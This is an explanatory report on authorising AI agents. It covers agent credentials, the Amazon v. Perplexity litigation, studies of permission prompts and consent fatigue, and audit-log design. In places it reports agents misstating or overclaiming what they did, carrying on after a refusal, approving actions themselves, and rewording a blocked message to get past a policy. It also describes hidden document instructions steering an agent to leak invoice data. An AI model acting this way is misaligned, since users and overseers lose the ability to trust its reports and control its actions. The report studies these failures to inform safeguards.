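The shop then applies the limits Ruth set for that agent. In one test, the shop gave a low-trust agent a customer's email address but withheld the phone number. The shop also logs each agent out after a period that depends on its trust level. In Kim and Kim's example settings, this happens two hours after a high-trust agent first connects and five minutes after a low-trust agent does.

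Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level. Every valid login succeeded, and every attempt failed when the agent used a wrong key, was unauthorised or tried to collect a key twice. This shows the software follows its own rules, but Kim and Kim did not test it against a determined attacker or with real customers. They tested expiry but not whether Ruth could end a session early.

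It was also slow. The agents took 127 to 140 seconds on average to start up and retrieve the permitted data, even though the agent, server and shop ran on the same supercomputer with no network delay. Ruth could probably reorder the ink herself in that time. A faster model might help, since Kim and Kim attribute the differences in speed between trust levels to the model's varying response time.

The demonstration restricts which of Ruth's details an agent can read more tightly than it restricts what the agent can buy. To make a mock purchase, a highly trusted agent retrieves her address, phone number and card details from the shop and enters them in a form. The agent therefore sees the card number, which may be more useful to a thief than the shop password. A real shop could avoid these problems by charging the saved card itself and enforcing a spending limit, as the booking site did for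 Alice.

Few shops are likely to build such a system if every agent needs a different one. A common standard would help, but the FIDO Alliance's work on credentials for agents was still at an early stage in August 2026. Ruth can't yet expect a shop to accept these credentials.

The table compares the three approaches with giving the agent the password.

| Approach | Does the agent see the secret? | Can the owner narrow access? | Can the owner revoke it alone? | Can the site tell agent from owner? |
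|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password given to the agent | Yes | No | No | Not reliably |
| Broker that fills in the password | No, according to 1Password | Only by choosing which sites it may log in to | Future logins, yes; an open session may continue | Not reliably |
| Intermediary that carries out actions | No | Yes, as finely as its rules allow | Yes, at the intermediary | Not if it uses the owner's login |
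| Agent session issued by the site | Only a temporary key | Yes, as finely as the site allows | Yes, at the latest when the session expires | Yes |

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A site that can recognise agents can also refuse them. The first major US case on this concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's Amazon account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

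According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon objected in November 2024 to a feature that bought goods through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. After Comet came out in 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them (Amazon, 2025).

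Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. This made commercial sense, because an agent that identifies itself to a shop that doesn't want it may lose its customers there. Amazon also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

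Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it illegal to intentionally access a computer without authorization. The case therefore raised the questions of who was accessing Amazon's computers and whether the customer's permission was enough to authorize that access.

### Earlier cases on borrowed logins

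The precedent that best suited Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. During a promotion, Power had messages sent through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook told Power to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their credentials with that company. On that reading, Ruth's permission no longer protects an agent company once the shop has told it to stop.

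That year the same court also decided *United States v. Nosal*, a case about a login borrowed from an employee. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm and wanted information from its database. The firm had ended access for him and two former colleagues who were working with him, so they used the login of an assistant who still worked there. The court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because the firm had withdrawn their permission and the assistant couldn't restore it. A dissenting judge warned that the same reasoning could make ordinary password sharing a crime.

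Perplexity relied on a lower-court decision, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022). BrandTotal made a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to consenting users as they browsed. The court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for this under the CFAA because the extension collected data that had already reached the user's computer and did not contact Facebook's servers itself.

### The arguments and the rulings

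Perplexity argued that its computers never accessed Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer, and screenshots went to Perplexity only after that. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. On this view, the Assistant has no intentions of its own and only carries out the customer's.

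Amazon replied that Safari acts only when the user clicks, while the Assistant navigates the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's. Amazon also argued that the BrandTotal decision was irrelevant because that extension only tracked what the user was already doing.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, indicated that the decision was close but sided with Amazon in March 2026. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and her ruling implied that it needed both.

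The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. At the June hearing, one judge worried that upholding the order could have "unintended consequences" because the CFAA is decades older than AI shopping bots (Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026)).

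On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three-judge panel that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that this word means a person or a company. The panel reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and that the customer used it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's systems merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

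The panel distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on authorization. It also relied on a rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Smith noted that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, a result Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

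Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the panel doubted that this would do much harm to Amazon's goodwill, since customers had chosen to use the tool. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

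### What the ruling leaves undecided

The court found that the customer was probably the one entering the account, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission or whether a customer's permission outweighs a website's objection. The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the panel limited it to the facts it had been given. Smith left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself is entering Amazon's servers.

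Two agents doing the same task with the same permission could therefore have different legal positions depending on where their browsers run. Comet runs on the customer's computer, while ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine that contacts the website directly. A website could argue that the company operating the remote machine is itself gaining access, as Power did. No ruling in this case settles that argument. The distinction may also discourage the use of cloud browsers, even though they can expose fewer of the user's other accounts.

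The digital-rights group EFF, which had submitted a brief explaining how Comet works, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also approved but thought Perplexity could still face other claims. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the decision leaves the customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might sue them instead.

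Goldman sees a reasonable case on each side. Amazon had clearly said it didn't want this agent in its store, and website owners need the power to shut out attackers. But if every site could ban agents by contract, people might break the law or a contract by accident unless they checked the terms of each site they visited. He also expects owners to claim more control than they need.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

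The panel noted that its decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon used those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Customers themselves agree to those conditions, so Ruth could break her contract with Amazon by using an agent even if the agent's maker has broken no hacking law.

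On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon said Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. If Amazon can prove this, and the contradiction concerns how the Assistant reaches the store, it could provide the different evidence that Smith's opinion allowed for.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's food to the app's own customers, while Muse logs in for someone who is already Amazon's customer. Amazon also has a business reason to object, since agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

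Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps passwords and payment methods in secure storage and uses them without being able to see them. A broker such as 1Password's could do more to address the complaint about credentials, but Muse would still not be identified, because Amazon would see an ordinary customer logging in.

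## Do permission prompts and standing rules give people real control?

Permission prompts and standing rules give people some control over an AI agent, but less than they feel they have. When prompted, people often approve actions they never requested, and they pay less attention as the prompts add up. Setting rules in advance could avoid this, but in an experiment that compared the two methods, most people chose the rule "ask me first", so they still got prompts.

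### Three ways to supervise an agent

In a study Yan ran in August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

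One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which an AI model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

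| Result | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for overreach that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules also didn't reliably save time compared with approving each action.

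### Why standing rules blocked less

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "do it automatically". They faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules stopped 31 and the automatic rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133.

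The rules that decided requests in advance therefore did little harm. If participants had approved only 40% of those 199 requests, the same rate as the first group, about 95 overreach actions would have run. Standing rules would then have blocked about 61% of attempted overreach actions, slightly more than asking for approval of each action did.

It isn't clear why they approved so many. Seeing fewer requests can't fully explain it, because the automated-review group saw about as many and approved fewer of them. Some people who would have refused had already chosen "never", so they weren't asked. But this accounts for only part of the gap, since 60% of all overreach ran under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

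For private information, the "ask" rule protected people less than "never" would have. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping a necessary action. Of the 35 participants, 10 chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 whether it could read their private messages, 17 agreed. Participants had set the rule without knowing what the assistant would ask for, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice.

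People may approve an unrequested action because they welcome it. That could explain why all 31 people who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain as a real preference. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. Those who had answered "never" for a kind of action later received 56 requests for it and approved 24. They may have reconsidered or clicked without much thought.

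Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem in a preliminary study of 12 people, whose oversight of AI often lapsed without their noticing.

Yan's experiment lasted about 11 minutes and didn't risk participants' own money or data. People might be more careful with a real bank account, or less careful after months of requests. The categories were also broad. "Spending money" covered both an airport ride the user wanted and a lounge pass they hadn't requested, so neither "never" nor "do it automatically" suited both. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them.

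In a working system, software would also have to decide which category each action belongs to, and it could make mistakes. Yan's prototype, which the participants did not use, failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### Rules for sharing data

People seem more willing to commit to a rule when it covers something specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no.

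In the study by Wu and colleagues, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, which is easy to do across 20 permission questions, but on average they chose it for about a third of the data that a task needed. In Yan's study, only 10 of 140 rules let the assistant act automatically. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Wu and colleagues asked about one piece of data for one task, while Yan asked about whole categories of action.

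Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't need, to imitate an agent's mistake. On these questions, the share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, and the share who chose "always share" fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall, because five questions gave people fewer chances to choose any option. Many participants still missed the mistakes. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought the task required it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't.

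Participants split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials, and were at least as divided on this as on any other kind of data. A default setting for credentials would therefore go against the wishes of about half the participants.

Wu and colleagues also built a program that learns from a person's past choices and predicts the next one. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it predicted sharing in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Keeping only its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of requests for the person to decide. Even a perfect predictor would repeat people's mistakes, and 97% of participants shared more than a task needed at least once.

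### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are too many. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied it among software practitioners, who receive such requests from coding agents all day. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another, rushing to deliver work, often approved requests without much thought.

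People may behave less carefully than they report. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.

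Anthropic was testing its own product and had a reason to want this result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also does not report how often the review wrongly blocked harmless commands in the test. But the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with consent fatigue.

Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read descriptions in everyday language and saw at most 18 requests, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones, which is probably closer to daily use.

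Some people switch permission requests off. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Requests that didn't show what would happen played a part in 31, some of which also involved automatic approval. One example is a routine-looking command to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see. All the reports were of cases where something had gone wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

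People ignored and misunderstood permission requests long before AI agents existed. Early Android apps listed their permissions at installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 finding by Felt and colleagues that few users paid attention to these lists or understood them. Phones later switched to asking for permission when an app needed something. Wu and colleagues point out that this works because a phone app uses only a handful of protected resources, while an agent may need many pieces of data for one task. Forgotten permissions have also been a problem in finance, where some apps kept collecting bank data based on a single past approval.

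### What commercial agents let people change

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to let an AI model decide with little explanation.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission and had no setting to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft. Users could stop this only by blocking the tool or removing its access. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

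Permissions could also outlast the task. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Companies change these products often, and in October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps.

The research proposals were often no better at letting people change their minds. Only six of the 21 clearly let users edit or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

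Refusing a request may not give people control either. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still following the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. For example, someone might want to stop an agent from reading one password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

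### Requests for a password in the middle of a task

An agent may also ask the user to log in partway through a task. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to make slides, and it repeatedly told them to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One participant had expected to see an outline and designs first. Another said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information".

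These requests could train people to type a password whenever an agent stops and asks for one. A malicious web page could then imitate the request, or planted text could cause the agent to make one. The user didn't choose the page, so they may not know whether it should require a login, and they have a reason to comply because the task is half finished. None of the studies here tested a fake login request, but Hossain and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues showing that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

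Agents could reduce the danger by listing the accounts they need before they start. A credential broker that fills in passwords would also help, because users wouldn't normally type them and could treat any request for one as suspicious.

### Asking less often

Four remedies come up repeatedly: asking users only about serious actions, having them approve a whole plan, letting permissions expire, and stating consequences plainly. Researchers have tested versions of each with users, except for expiring permissions.

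*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or confirmation for high-impact actions, while low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards. Payments, deletions and credential handling would each have an explicit level of oversight. People already make a similar distinction, with 77% in Salerno's survey saying they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

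The closest thing to a test is Yan's automated review, which cut requests from 18 to 10. Participants still completed 97% of the necessary actions, but they blocked no more overreach than people who approved everything. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer requests save people effort, but they still have to recognise which ones to refuse.

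The timing of requests matters too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps took 13.54% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The results support letting people correct an agent early, but they don't show that people would catch more overreach that way.

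Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should also show whether an action can be undone. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Neither study tested these ideas.

### Approving a whole plan

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight methods. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but these methods did not help people as much with stopping a problematic action once it appeared.

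People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because of their quality rather than their safety.

A plan can't cover everything an agent encounters later. If Ruth approves a plan to find and pay her electricity bill, she can't tell from the plan that the agent will come across an email with a false account number. Checking the agent's work as it goes also carries a risk. Hossain and colleagues report that one interface, tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

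### Letting permissions expire

No one appears to have tested automatic expiry with users of AI agents. It would end forgotten permissions, such as those in old Cowork sessions, without anyone having to remember them. Access tokens already support it. But each renewal is another request, and a short interval can cut off access that people still want, as it did under the European banking rules. Expiry also wouldn't stop an agent from overreaching within minutes of getting permission.

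### Stating the consequences

A permission request can look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

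Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
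| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the plausible effect ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. Stating the consequence also made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Real users, who would see far fewer unsafe requests, might not spend half a minute on each request.

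Plain language alone is probably not enough. The requests in Yan's study also described each action in everyday words, with the amount or recipient, and participants still approved many that went beyond the task. One difference is that Hossain's better versions reminded people of their own instructions as they decided.

Hossain and colleagues also tested letting their software block actions itself, without human reviewers. Out of 120 runs with planted attacks, the number in which an unsafe action went through fell from 52 to 6 with one AI model and from 58 to 7 with another. With blocking on, each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The software could block unsafe actions because the user had stated a firm limit, "summary totals only", whereas an "ask" rule gives it no such limit to enforce.

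## What must a log record to show who did what?

To show who did what, a log must record the person, the agent and its version, the permission the agent used, the action and its target, the time, any approval, and any other agent involved. If the agent logs in with a shared password, most of this is missing from the log. Even a complete log can't prove that the person wanted the action, and it is of little use if nobody reads it.

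### One wrong flight, three log lines

Suppose Alice's travel agent booked a $380 flight to Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. She says she never chose it and asks for her money back. The table uses invented details to show what the booking site might have logged under three arrangements.

| How the agent got access | Line in the booking site's log |
|---|---|
| Shared password | 3 November, 10:42. User: Alice. Bought one ticket to Portland, Maine, $380. |
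| Credential broker | The same line |
| Delegated token | 3 November, 10:42. For: Alice. By: travel agent. Grant 81: one flight, at most $400, by Friday. Bought one ticket to Portland, Maine, $380. |

If Alice shares her password with an agent, the site's log shows only that someone with her password bought the ticket, and the site will probably treat her as the buyer. Alice may still have her conversation with the agent, but nothing in the log connects it to the purchase. An investigator could check the internet address, but an agent running on Alice's laptop would have the same address as Alice.

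A credential broker keeps a second log. It might show that the agent asked for Alice's login at 10:39, she approved, and the broker filled in the password at 10:40. Alice can use this to show that an agent entered her account shortly before the purchase. If the site records when each session began, an investigator with both logs can match the broker's login to the session in which someone bought the ticket. That is strong evidence against the agent but not proof, because Alice could have taken over the open browser. With only its own log, the site can't establish more than it could if Alice had shared her password with the agent.

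With a delegated token, the site can establish on its own that the purchase came from the travel agent and stayed within the grant. Alice can show that the request didn't come from her own login, and an investigator can see that the grant didn't specify a destination. But the log line doesn't show whether Alice asked for "Portland" or "Portland, Oregon", so it doesn't settle who should pay for the mistake.

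### The minimum record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. When an auditor checks an action against a rule, the log may show that the action complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the matter undecidable. The paper proves that if the rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the matter is undecidable however many events the log contains.

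Suppose the booking site requires a customer's approval for any fare above 300 dollars that an agent buys. The token line above has no field for approval, so it doesn't show whether the 380-dollar purchase broke the rule. Checking which fields are needed to answer other likely questions gives a minimum record.

| Field | Entry for Alice's flight | What would be undecidable without it |
|---|---|---|
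| Person | Alice | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent and version | Travel agent, version 4.2 | Which program acted, and whether its maker has changed it since |
| Grant | Number 81: one flight, at most $400, by Friday | Whether the agent had permission |
| Action and target | Bought one ticket to Portland, Maine, $380 | What the agent did |
| Time | 3 November, 10:42 | Whether the grant was still valid |
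| Approval | Not requested | Whether anyone agreed to this purchase |
| Link to another agent | Ticketing agent, task 12, at the travel agent's request | Which agent started the purchase |

The approval field needs an entry even when nobody approved anything, because a blank could mean either that the agent didn't ask or that the software didn't record the answer. The log should also include refused attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked around the block.

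The link between agents is easy to lose. If the log shows only that the ticketing agent bought the ticket, an investigator may never find the travel agent that chose Maine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for one agent calling another. The record identifies both agents, the parent task, the permissions and the outcome, but none of its 12 fields identifies the person. An investigator would have to find that person through another record of the same job.

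*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fuller log that also includes the user's instruction, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule that allowed or blocked the action. Alice's case shows why these might be worth keeping. The minimum record identifies the agent that bought the wrong ticket, but the instruction would show whether the agent misread it or Alice left out the state.

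### What a signature proves

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, the log is hash-chained: each entry includes a checksum that depends on the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, the system also signs entries with a private key, and outsiders can check the signatures without trusting the system. They report that checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

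A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key and that nobody has altered the entry since. It doesn't show who controlled the key at the time, or that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If faulty software records and signs an approval that Alice never gave, the signature will still be valid.

If Alice signed the purchase herself, the record would link it to her more directly, but it still wouldn't prove what she understood. Her phone might show "PWM, $380", and she might tap "approve" because she expected a flight to Portland, not knowing that PWM is the airport code for Portland, Maine. The signature would prove only that the approval of those details came from her phone. The experiments on permission prompts found that people approve many requests they never wanted.

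Booth and colleagues list this as an open problem. They ask how to keep a party from credibly denying an action (non-repudiation) and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization. The Better Identity Coalition, in comments summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, wants logs to distinguish what the person intended from what the agent did. For Alice, that would mean storing her instruction separately from the purchase, so that the purchase isn't taken as evidence of what she wanted.

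### Why the agent shouldn't keep the only log

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes the user a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs that the surrounding software recorded automatically. In 5,115 sessions with coding agents, the summary mentioned about one action in eleven. When agents departed further from their original plans, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done.

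The one-in-eleven figure may make the summaries look worse than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only the final message with the log of the whole session, and matched each statement to at most one action, so a summary that correctly said "I updated 12 files" would get credit for only one update. A good summary also leaves out routine steps. But a user who wants to know everything an agent did in an account can't rely on a summary.

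Agents also make false or misleading reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't say the review was incomplete. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported online, found 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misstating what they had done. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files when it had missed one.

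The booking site has the best record of the purchase, because the purchase happens on its computers. But it doesn't receive Alice's instruction or the pages the agent read elsewhere, so the software that runs the agent has to log those. That software should write its log automatically and store it where the agent can't edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

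The site may want to keep the sale and the agent's maker may want to avoid blame, so Alice should be able to get a copy of each log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their logs consistent. An internet draft proposes a common format with hash-chained and optionally signed entries, but *AUDITA* (2026) notes that the format allows only one writer per log and doesn't record how one agent's work led to another's.

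### A log that users rarely opened

A Stanford project tested limited, logged access with human assistants. Its lead researcher, Nicolas Kokkalis, wanted help with his email but was wary of giving a stranger his account. "What if they change the password of my account?" he asked in *Hand over your email inbox to boost productivity, researchers say* (2013). In his team's survey of 585 Americans, 38.1% said they would share no email with a remote assistant, and only 4.1% would share the whole inbox.

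In *EmailValet*, Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) describe an email program they built. An assistant logged in to a restricted view of the user's inbox, which by default showed the 100 most recent messages and had no search. The assistant could read those messages and turn requests in them into a to-do list, but could not delete anything. Users could hide messages from certain people or about certain subjects, such as banking. Icons showed which messages the assistant had handled, and a log listed every action.

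In a one-week trial, 28 students shared three paid assistants. Only 16 took part consistently enough for the researchers to measure their results. They completed 58.4% of their email tasks when they could see the assistant's list, compared with 29.3% when they had to make their own list and 26.3% with neither. Eighteen of the 28 felt uneasy about sharing their email at first. Ten of those became more comfortable during the week, and nobody became less comfortable.

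The participants rarely used the log or the other monitoring features. Kokkalis and colleagues, who call these features a "security blanket", had expected them to deter misuse and reassure users, as a security camera does. Everyone in the trial had the log, so the study can't show whether it had either effect. Deterrence may also carry over poorly to AI agents because, unlike paid assistants, they have no job to lose if the client sees them do something wrong.

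### When the exception becomes routine

In many hospitals, a log is supposed to replace a strict limit on access. Staff can open a record they don't normally have access to if they give a reason and the system logs it. This "break-the-glass" access exists because a doctor may need information that nobody predicted they would need. Researchers have also suggested it for patients' relatives.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative, so checking it for misuse wasn't feasible.

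*Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern at a large Portuguese hospital. Portuguese law lets only certain specialists see genetic information. From May 2009, other staff who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning and had to give a reason. By the end of 2012, they had made 5,608 attempts and gone ahead with 3,071.

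| Reason given | Share of the 3,071 accesses |
|---|---|
| Preset: "I have urgency to see this report" | 40% |
| Preset: "I belong to the authorised group" | 27% |
| The person's own words | 33% |

One person chose the "authorised group" reason 131 times and never gave another. An investigator could learn little from any of those entries. In about half of the reasons people wrote themselves, they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. People outside the list of authorised staff made about nine in ten attempts, so the list was probably too short.

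The warning may still have prevented some snooping, because staff gave up on 45% of their attempts after seeing it. Before it existed, every such attempt succeeded. But most of those who gave up closed the browser, and the log doesn't show whether they were curious, confused or in need of the report.

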